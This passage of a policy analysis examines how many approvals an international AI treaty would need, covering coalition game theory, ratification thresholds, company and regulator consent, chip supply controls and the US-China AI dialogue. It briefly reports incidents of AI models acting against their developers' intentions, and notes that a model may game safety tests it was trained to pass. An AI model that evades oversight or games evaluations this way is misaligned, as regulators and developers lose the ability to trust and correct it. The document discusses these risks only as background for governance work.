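Barrett (1994) modeled the problem mathematically. No outside authority can enforce an international environmental agreement, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning each member must be better off staying in than leaving. *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) uses a simple version with ten players. Each player starts with 8 points. Contributing uses up 7 of them and gives all ten players 3 points each.

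A player who contributes alone pays 7 to get 3. If three players contribute, each gets 9 for a cost of 7 and finishes with 10, while the other seven finish with 17. A fourth player would pay 7 to gain another 3, so it stays out. If one of the three left, the other two would each get only 6 for a cost of 7 and would stop contributing, so none of the three gains by leaving. The self-enforcing group is the smallest one whose members gain by contributing. Its size is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number, so 7 ÷ 3 rounds up to three members.

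If all ten contributed, each would finish with 31. The group of three captures only 30 percent of the possible gain. If each contributor gave up 15.1 points instead of 7, the self-enforcing group would grow to six, but full participation would leave each player with only about 23. Self-enforcing agreements attract more members when there is less to gain from them. Barrett concludes that they can do little when many countries share a resource. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, is more hopeful about problems that involve only a few countries, citing a successful fur seal treaty among four.

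A minimum participation rule can change this result. Suppose the players agree that nobody will contribute unless all ten join. Each player then chooses between 31 points and 8, so anyone who cares only about points will join.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries would accept a minimum participation rule when they have a reason to free ride. In their three-stage game, countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies, such as how much to pollute. The model predicts that some but not all countries sign, and that the minimum keeps the signatories from leaving.

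Even countries that don't intend to sign can support the rule. In the ten-player game, an outsider gets 17 points if there is no rule and three players contribute. If the minimum is seven, each member gets 22 and an outsider gets 29. The seven stay because the group would collapse if any of them left.

Countries may also use the participation rule to free-ride. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) finds that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power can obtain a rule that lets it stay out. A government that argues for a low threshold may want to help the treaty take effect, or it may expect others to reach the threshold without it.

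### When a decisive vote raises the chance of approval

The rule works only if states believe the others will follow it. If nine of the ten players have joined and the tenth refuses, the nine get 28 points each if they go ahead anyway and 8 if they give up. A player who expects the others to go ahead can safely refuse. The test ban's signatories, for example, built most of its monitoring system without waiting for the missing ratifications.

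A decisive vote has the opposite effect on a state that prefers the status quo. Such a state does not want the treaty at all, so it has no interest in free riding, and the rule lets it keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone else.

Suppose that half of each state's 20 percent chance of refusing comes from the hope of free riding and half from real opposition. If the agreement cannot take effect without a particular state, that state cannot hope to free ride, and its chance of ratifying rises from 80 to 90 percent. If all 20 states must ratify, the chance that they do rises from 1.2 to 12 percent, which is still low. If the agreement instead needs 15 ratifications, including those of three named states, its chance rises from 46 to 65 percent, even if the other 17 states each remain only 80 percent likely to ratify.

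A decisive vote can therefore make a short list of required ratifications workable, but probably not a long one. For the all-states rule to match the any-15 rule's 80 percent chance of bringing the agreement into force, each state would need about a 99 percent chance of ratifying.

Negotiators can use the same figures to decide whether to name the three states. The any-15 rule gives a 46 percent chance of a treaty with all three and about a one-in-three chance of a treaty missing at least one. The named-state rule gives a 65 percent chance of a treaty with all three and no chance of a treaty missing any of them. On these assumptions, naming the three is better unless a treaty missing at least one would achieve more than about 56 percent of what a treaty with all three would.

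Thresholds may also help for a reason unrelated to free riding. Some governments hold back because they don't know whether others will cooperate. With a threshold, they know they won't be bound until enough others are. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes this uncertainty as a common obstacle that many treaties address with minimum participation rules.

### Players who refuse to let others ride free

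McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund tested these ideas with 72 people in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the players voted on how many members a coalition would need, and the number with the most votes became the rule. They then decided one by one whether to join, seeing how many others had already joined or refused. If enough joined, each member paid 10 points and everyone in the group benefited. If too few joined, nobody paid.

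In half of the groups, all six contributions were useful. Each contribution gave every player an average of 4.5 points, so the group did best when everyone joined. In the other half, only the first three contributions were useful, so the group did best when three players contributed and the other three benefited without contributing.

| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the most efficient threshold | 72% | 49% |
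| Coalitions formed after that choice | 95% | 47% |
| Rounds in which a coalition of any size formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Share of the maximum possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When a group needed all six players and adopted a rule requiring all six, the coalition almost always formed. When three were enough and the group adopted a threshold of three, the coalition failed to form more than half the time. Players with equal returns got 13.5 points as members of a three-player coalition and only 10 if no coalition formed, but they got 23.5 if the coalition formed without them.

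Most of these failures seem to have been deliberate. In 29 of the 31 cases, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for a threshold of three or more, and 18 of those players had voted for exactly three. They apparently wanted a coalition of three, provided other players paid for it.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this by *inequality aversion*, a dislike of earning less than others. In their model, a player values an outcome at its own earnings minus a fraction α of the average amount by which the other five players are ahead. If three free riders are each 10 points ahead and the two fellow members earn the same as the player, that average is 6 points. Joining earns the player 3.5 points more than blocking, so it blocks if 6α is greater than 3.5, or α is above about 0.58.

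The same dislike of free riding could explain why groups sometimes required too many members. In 22 of the 120 rounds in which three contributions were enough, all six players joined under a rule that required all six. This wasted half of their contributions but left no free riders.

These rates come from only 12 groups, whose members may have blocked coalitions partly to influence later rounds. But in a later version of the experiment, which reshuffled the groups between rounds, players also often blocked profitable coalitions that allowed free riding.

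McEvoy and Stranlund's experiment shows how the size of the gain from free riding matters. Undergraduates in groups of ten played four versions of the game, with 52 group rounds of each version, and the groups changed after every round. In each version, a coalition needed either three or six members to be worthwhile, and an outsider earned either 7 or 15 points more than a member.

| Members needed | Coalitions formed when outsiders earned 7 more | Coalitions formed when outsiders earned 15 more |
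|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 96% | 75% |
| 6 of 10 | 87% | 62% |

A larger advantage for outsiders reduced the number of successful coalitions at both thresholds. McEvoy and Stranlund had expected a higher threshold to help, because it leaves fewer free riders to resent, but they found no sign that it did. They suggest that larger coalitions may be harder to coordinate. Raising a threshold from 30 to 60 percent of the players therefore differs in kind from requiring everyone to join, because it adds members to find while still leaving some players free to stay out.

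Players can also gain by refusing early. If a coalition needs three members out of ten, then once seven have refused, the remaining three must all join or there will be no coalition. In *Not It*, McEvoy attributes this incentive to most coalitions not requiring everyone to take part. A government could do something similar by announcing early that its legislature will never ratify.

These players were undergraduates playing for small sums, and unlike governments, they did not have to answer to voters or rivals. But resentment of free riders also appears in treaty politics, for example in the US Senate's 1997 resolution against exempting developing countries from new climate commitments.

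A country outside an AI treaty could gain even more than a polluter does. It would enjoy the added safety, and its companies could also take customers from developers that had accepted limits. If governments react as the players did, a partial treaty that reduced this advantage, for instance by restricting outsiders' access to chips, would be easier to conclude.

### Which rules negotiators prefer

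Countries disagree about the threshold partly because it affects them differently. Kesternich (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, used a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations to find out which rules they wanted for a future treaty:

- Small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour a large minimum number of members.
- Industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters.
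- Countries in transition wanted a threshold based on emissions, low enough for the treaty to take effect without them.

The last preference fits the free-riding models closely. The first is harder to interpret, because a small country may want a large minimum either to get broad participation or to make its own ratification count for more.

Delegates to AI negotiations might divide along similar lines. States without frontier developers could ask for a high number of ratifications, while the United States and China could prefer a rule that depended mainly on their own ratifications. A country building its first large data centres might want a threshold that others could meet without it. These are guesses, because Kesternich asked about climate policy and the answers reflect the interests of particular emitters.

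### Which states an AI treaty would have to name

Drafters should require ratification by a named state only if the treaty would be pointless without that state and nothing else could replace its consent. For a limit on frontier training, the United States and China qualify. If either stayed out, its developers could keep training more capable models, and the other government would have little reason to restrict its own.

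These two governments are in a situation like the experiment in which all six players were needed. Neither can expect the other to accept a strict limit alone, so neither has much reason to wait for a free ride. This favours a rule that names both as required ratifiers, as long as each prefers a shared limit to none. If one would rather keep racing, no entry-into-force rule will help.

The case for requiring other countries to ratify is weaker. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. Chip controls would need cooperation from the Netherlands and South Korea, but both could cooperate through export licences or a separate agreement. Britain has important AI laboratories, though companies could move some of that work elsewhere if Britain alone stayed out.

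Each additional state whose ratification is required by name lowers the treaty's chance of entering into force. In the example with 20 states and 15 required ratifications, the chance is 55 percent with two named states, 46 percent with three and 31 percent with five. These figures don't account for the possibility that named states are more likely to ratify because their votes are decisive, but that effect would have to be larger to offset a longer list.

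The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a short list of required ratifiers that left out reluctant powers. France and China already had nuclear weapons in 1968, but the treaty could enter into force without them. It did so in 1970, and both joined in 1992. An AI treaty could similarly begin without a country that has a few capable developers, provided that the United States and China did not treat its absence as a reason to stay out too.

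A list of named states can also become outdated, because a country with no frontier developers when the text is written might have several by the time the last state on the list ratifies. A threshold based on computing capacity could account for such changes, but it would raise other problems.

### Using computing capacity as the threshold

Negotiators would first have to decide which country each data centre's computing capacity counts toward. An American company may own a data centre in the Gulf, fill it with chips made in Taiwan and rent it to a developer in Europe. Counting by location would credit the capacity to the host country, while counting by ownership would credit it to the United States.

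The choice can create or remove a veto. In the invented example, the largest state hosts 50 percent of capacity, so it can block a treaty that requires ratification by states with 60 percent of capacity. If its companies also own another 10 percent abroad and the treaty counts capacity by ownership, that state can bring the treaty into force alone. Negotiators can prevent one state from doing so by also requiring a minimum number of ratifications. If the treaty required any 15 ratifications and 60 percent of capacity by location, the chance of entry into force would be 67 percent.

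They would also have to choose a date for measuring each state's share. Montreal and Kyoto used a past year, so no country could change its share afterwards. With AI, figures from a past year might soon be badly out of date. But if the treaty used current figures, states could gain or lose vetoes while others were still ratifying. If the largest state's share fell from 50 to 35 percent, the others would have 65 percent and could meet a 60 percent threshold without it. A state could also build data centres to protect its veto, even though the treaty was meant to limit AI development.

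If entry into force depends on figures as well as a count of ratifications, someone has to check those figures. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, has considered a similar problem in a draft protocol that would need 20 ratifications and a minimum total of financial contributions from its members, proposed at $4.5 million. A treaty's *depositary*, the office that receives ratifications, normally checks documents. According to UNCITRAL's slides, verifying financial commitments is outside the depositary's usual work.

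Computing capacity would be harder to verify than promised payments, because companies and armed forces keep some of it secret. Negotiators could probably solve this most simply by agreeing on a table of national shares and attaching it to the treaty. The depositary would then only have to add up the shares of the states that had ratified. Negotiators would still argue about the table, but they would have to settle it before ratification began.

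### How a named state gains bargaining power

A veto discourages a state from free riding, but it also lets the state demand payment for its consent. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to the other states together and would cost 10 to a state whose ratification is required. A payment of 10 would cover that state's cost, but it could hold out for almost 100, because the others get nothing without it. If another state could take its place for 20, the first state could not expect much more than 20.

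If several named states must all ratify, each can try to claim most of the 100. Their demands may then add up to more than the treaty is worth, and it may fail even though everyone could gain from it. Each state also has a reason to wait, because the last to ratify is in the strongest position when the others have already decided. Russia gained concessions over the Kyoto Protocol this way.

In return for ratifying, a named state could demand something other than money, such as access to chips, an exemption for military systems or a higher compute threshold. Exemptions and higher thresholds would weaken the treaty itself.

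The United States and China could reduce the advantage of going last by ratifying on the same day, as they did with the Paris Agreement. A treaty can also let willing states go ahead without the others. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region, but allowed each state to waive them for itself. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that had waived them. Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the conditions until 1994.

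A waiver makes it harder for one state to hold up the rest, but it also restores the incentive to free-ride. If the United States knew that China and the others could waive the requirement for American ratification, it could wait to see whether they did. China would probably not limit its own developers while American companies carried on, so the waiver might never be used.

For the same reason, naming the United States and China would add little to their bargaining power. Neither would go ahead without the other, even if the list left one of them off. Naming the Netherlands or South Korea would change more. Each already has influence through its chip industry, but being named would also let it block a limit on training that the other states were ready to adopt.

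## Securing clearances from companies and regulators

Governments can bring a treaty into force without AI developers' approval, but it will work only if companies change how they train and release models and regulators can check that they have. Designs A, B and C count the companies as two to four industry groups, each able to refuse. Whether a company can refuse in practice depends on the consequences of refusing.

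If a government has only asked a company to do something, the company can block it by refusing, so its consent is a true clearance. If a law imposes the duty and a regulator can punish a breach, the company cannot legally refuse. It may disobey, go to court or lobby for a different law, but the duty remains unless the court challenge or lobbying succeeds. An analyst can then take the company off the list of clearances and instead estimate how likely it is to comply.

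### Power without a legal veto

A company with no legal power to refuse may still have considerable practical power, because it holds the models, the data about them and most of the people who understand both. If a regulator wants to know how many operations a training run used, it can roughly check the company's answer against the number of chips and the electricity bill. But if the treaty banned models that could help someone design a pathogen, external measurements would not show whether a model complied. The regulator would need access to the model, people skilled at testing it, and an honest account of what the company had already found.

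*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observes that officials often lack the information to know when to intervene and the technical tools to carry out a policy. Its list of unsolved problems includes giving outsiders access to models and verifying what a cluster of chips has been computing. The people who could solve such problems mostly work outside government. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites an estimate that 60 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government.

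A company benefits from withholding its test results if officials have the burden of proof, but not if the company must show that its model is safe.

### What companies delivered after Seoul

The best record of voluntary consent starts with the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks from its models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the results, gives the position in December 2025:

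| Result | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing practices; Samsung, a framework for AI on its devices |
| Had not published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

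Although 60 percent of the signatories delivered, that figure would be a poor estimate of *p* for any particular company. The largest American developers all published. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) had published, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. Three companies are too few to give a rate, but the lack of Chinese successes in the voluntary record is relevant to estimating the chances of a US-China accord.

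Publishing a safety framework also commits a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median score.

The frameworks have since become fuller. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, but says the documents still have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

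Voluntary restraint sometimes involves more than paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI models acted against their developers' intentions (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). But each company chose when to slow down and by how much, and could speed up again without asking anyone. When the Seoul commitments came out, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that posed extreme risks, but said that formal regulation would have to back it up (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

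### Refusing the EU's code

The EU has such a law, the AI Act, and companies' responses to it show that a refusal matters much less when a duty already exists. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that describes one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave the number as 26 in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

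Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Signing mainly makes compliance easier. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. These advantages probably explain why Mistral AI, which had published no framework after Seoul, signed a code with a much longer list of requirements.

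artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules by demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only months old, so nobody knows yet how a large developer would respond to an order it disliked.

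A company can still refuse by leaving the market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing uncertainty about regulation. Threatening to leave works against one region, but it would work less well against a treaty that covered most of a company's customers.

### Who controls an outside evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to closer outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments or most laws require. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators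 working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work.

Two days after that report, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI announced terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

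| Step | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses |
| Scope | Anthropic grants employee-like access | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

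The companies gave up their veto over publication, a real concession that Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But they kept a say at the other steps, and redaction can matter as much as a veto.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

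Anthropic cut nothing from the first team's work, although it had an unlimited right to do so, but cut a great deal from the second team's. This is probably because the first team had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the second had seen extensive private data and could have revealed far more. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

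Anthropic allowed METR to disagree with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a treaty, a foreign government reading such a review would have to take METR's word for much of it. Negotiators could let a treaty body see the unredacted evidence in confidence, but that would require either the company's consent or a law, as well as the consent of a home government that may regard the same material as a national asset. Even then, an evaluator can only report its findings, and the developer decides what to do about them unless a law provides otherwise.

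### The US government withdraws two models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could block a developer's models without the developer's consent. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

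This is strong evidence that an American developer has no veto over the release of its own models when the executive branch is determined to act. The department acted under powers it already had, so Congress did not have to vote. The department's action also casts doubt on how voluntary the framework is, since a company that receives a request knows the government may be able to issue an order instead.

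The restriction is much weaker evidence about how a government would act under an international duty. The administration acted by choice and was free to lift the restriction, which it did after 19 days. A treaty would oblige it to act even when it didn't want to, perhaps against a company whose models its own armed forces were using. Export controls are also poorly suited to enforcing a cap on training, because they only restrict what reaches foreigners. A developer that withdraws a model from the market still has it and can go on training the next one.

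Other governments would also need to see that Washington was enforcing the limit. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Secret enforcement may restrain American companies, but it gives Beijing no reason to restrain Chinese ones. An American order does not bind Chinese developers, so a shared limit would need a Chinese authority willing to enforce it.

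### The regulator's own clearances

A law removes the companies' legal power to refuse, but the regulator then needs its own clearances. Someone has to give it a statute, a budget, staff, technical standards and the right to inspect.

Suppose a treaty relied on voluntary reviews of five developers, and each developer could hold up its review at four points: the choice of evaluator, the scope, the redactions and the timing. A full round would need 20 clearances. If each had a 95 percent chance, the chance of getting all 20 would be 36 percent. If a law settled those four points, the treaty would need only five clearances, all from the regulator, and the chance of getting them all would be 77 percent at the same odds. The law would be the better option as long as each of the five had more than an 81 percent chance. Its advantage would grow in later years, because the companies would have to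 consent again to every voluntary round, while the statute would stay in force.

Regulators may not reach 81 percent. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Lawrence and colleagues could verify that fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements had been implemented. They went line by line through two executive orders and a 2020 law on AI in government, then searched public records in October and November 2022 for proof that agencies had done what each line required.

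For more than half of the 45 requirements, the researchers could not determine whether the agencies had complied, so some of these may have been met. The requirements covered the agencies' own work, such as planning, hiring and listing the AI systems they used, and none limited what developers could build. The study is therefore evidence about whether the US government can prepare itself to govern AI, which a treaty would also depend on.

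The details bear on several of the five clearances:

- **Statute.** Agencies with regulatory powers had to publish a plan identifying the laws under which they could regulate AI. Of 41 agencies that probably had to, five did. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes, while the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Commerce, which withdrew Anthropic's models in 2026, published no plan.
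- **Staff.** The government's personnel office missed its deadline to create a job category for AI specialists, and had not estimated how many each agency needed.
- **Guidance.** The White House budget office issued its memorandum on regulating AI about 16 months late, and did not say which agencies had to follow it.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They allow for other explanations, such as agencies being slow to carry out a departing president's orders. Several agencies published their missing inventories of AI systems after the findings came out, so public embarrassment may push agencies to comply.

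According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later federal audit, agencies fully implemented all 13 requirements that the auditors selected from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, each due by March 2024. Many were steps that the White House could push through quickly, such as setting up councils. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By that July, Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 94 AI requirements with effects across the government. Agencies can evidently meet deadlines that their leaders care about, but a regulator that depends on an executive order can lose its mandate as soon as a president revokes the order. A statute would last longer, although Congress would still decide the regulator's funding each year.

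Technical standards are harder, because money and political will may not be enough to produce them. Cotra argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' commitments. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass that test. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on the risk of losing control until someone works out how to measure that risk.

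A country's implementing law can restore a veto over inspections that a treaty's negotiators thought they had removed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single government's vote can stop a challenge inspection. The US implementing law, passed in October 1998, lets the government obtain a warrant when a company refuses to admit inspectors, so the company has no veto. But the law also allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Governments would probably demand the same exception in an AI treaty, and they could apply it to almost any frontier data centre.

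### Chips as a point of enforcement

Regulators could depend less on developers by controlling what developers buy. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Google and others design for themselves. TSMC relies on machines that only ASML makes. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, produce almost all of the fast memory the chips need.

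A treaty could first require suppliers to report who bought the chips, which would show regulators which organisations could carry out a large training run. It could then require suppliers to refuse sales to anyone who did not accept inspections. Even if dozens of developers wanted to exceed the limit, a handful of suppliers could deny all of them new hardware.

Here the need for many clearances helps the treaty, because a developer's supply chain stops if any indispensable link stops. Suppose three successive links each have a single supplier, and each supplier's government has an independent 70 percent chance of cutting off a developer that breaks the rules. The chance that at least one government does so is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 percent. If there were only one link, with three interchangeable suppliers in different countries, all three governments would have to cut the developer off, and the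 chance of that would be 34 percent. Enforcement is therefore easier when each link has few suppliers, and a new competitor at any link can make it harder.

Reporting depends on every supplier, because one that keeps no records leaves a gap the others can't fill. Reuel and colleagues list verifying a chip's location and making hardware tamper-resistant as open problems. They describe many such tools as speculative, and warn that hardware that monitors a developer could also be used to spy on legitimate users.

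Stopping sales leaves a developer with the chips it already has. If the rest of the world's computing capacity doubled each year, a developer cut off today would have a quarter of its former share after two years, but could still train at today's scale. Chip controls therefore work better for capping growth than for forcing a cut below present levels. Some developers had already exceeded the MIRI draft's limit by 2024, so enforcing it would require finding and supervising existing chips. A developer might also rent capacity abroad, in which case the treaty would again need the cooperation of cloud providers.

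Suppliers gain little legal power, since their governments can order them to stop selling. Those governments hold the veto, mainly the United States. Its export rules cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they can often bind TSMC as well as Nvidia. The United States also has considerable influence over the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. If a treaty relied on chip controls, the United States could enforce the limit against most other countries, but few of them could enforce it against American developers.

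China would have good reason to object. It might accept chip controls only if an international body decided when to use them, which would add a clearance, or if it kept some hold over the United States, such as its control of most of the world's rare earth refining. It is also trying to escape the controls with AI chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. Each improvement in those chips weakens the American position. Negotiators who want to enforce an agreement through the chip supply may have more leverage now than in several years, but China, which they most need to persuade, can expect better terms if it waits.

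## Reducing the number of clearances and what is lost by it

Negotiators who expect too many refusals can redesign an agreement so that it needs fewer clearances. They have six main ways to do this, several of which only postpone a clearance or change its form.

| Option | Effect on the list of clearances | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start with few parties | Removes every clearance in the other countries | Developers there face no limit |
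| Use an executive agreement | Removes the US Senate's two-thirds vote | A later president can leave more easily |
| Apply the treaty provisionally | Postpones ratification | A government can stop by giving notice |
| Agree on a framework first | Postpones approval of specific limits | Each later protocol needs its own ratifications |
| Delegate technical updates | Removes repeated approvals of new thresholds | Governments accept limits they have not yet seen |
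| Let amendments bind unless a state objects | Removes the need for active approval | Legislatures may never debate the change |

Starting with few parties removes the most clearances, since Design A needs 14 fewer than the 20 in Design B. Using an executive agreement helps less if it caps training, because Congress would probably still have to pass a law.

### Starting before ratification

Under *provisional application*, governments carry out a treaty before it enters into force. Design B's eight governments and four industry groups could begin while the eight legislatures were still deliberating. If each clearance has a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting those 12 is 28 percent, compared with 12 percent for all 20.

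The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, but governments had to apply many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. A country with no law on frontier AI could promise very little on those terms.

Provisional duties can still be serious. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaching the treaty. Legislators who know of this case may object to provisional application, which would again make their clearance necessary before an agreement takes effect.

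A framework convention, like the one Singapore has proposed for AI, leaves specific limits to later protocols. Governments agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985, and the first binding limits took effect less than four years later under the Montreal Protocol. They agreed on a climate framework in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol's limits did not enter into force until 2005. A framework on AI might therefore gain support quickly with no assurance that limits would soon follow.

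### Updates that take effect unless states object

Updates can require more clearances than the original treaty. If Design B's eight states each had to approve a new compute threshold every year for ten years, 80 clearances would be needed. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of being given, the chance of getting all 80 would be 45 percent. Delegating the updates to a technical body, or to a vote of the members like the one that adjusts the Montreal Protocol's limits, removes most of these clearances.

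Drafters can instead keep each state's right to refuse but count silence as acceptance. Governments made this change for shipping safety. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two thirds of its members to accept an amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 convention that replaced it, most technical amendments take effect by a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

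Suppose 20 states consider a new compute threshold. Each independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting it in time, a 25 percent chance of doing nothing and a 5 percent chance of objecting.

| The new threshold takes effect | Chance |
|---|---|
| If all 20 accept | 0.08% |
| If two thirds accept | 61% |
| Unless anyone objects | 36% |
| Unless more than a third object | Over 99.9% |

The states' opinions are the same in every row.

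An objector can usually stay exempt from the change. The United States, for example, rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, and they took effect for most other countries in September 2025. Such an exemption would work badly for a limit on frontier AI, because China would have little reason to observe a stricter threshold that did not apply to American developers. The treaty could let an objection from either country suspend the change for everyone. Each would keep a veto but would have to use it openly and by a deadline.

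### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China made an agreement on AI that needed very few clearances. In May 2026 their presidents met in Beijing and agreed that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of existing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, the trade teams are a stable channel because they already meet fairly often, and this arrangement is likely to steer the dialogue towards trade-related matters such as export controls.

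At a summit in Washington later in September, the presidents formally established the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two commitments, so both sides have publicly accepted them.

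The agreement needed the consent of two leaders. No legislature had to vote on it, and no company had to change what it did. If each leader had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of success was 81 percent, compared with 53 percent for Design A.

The leaders left much undecided. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

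The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which also took effect without a Senate vote. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. Negotiators can therefore make specific commitments even in an agreement that needs few clearances.

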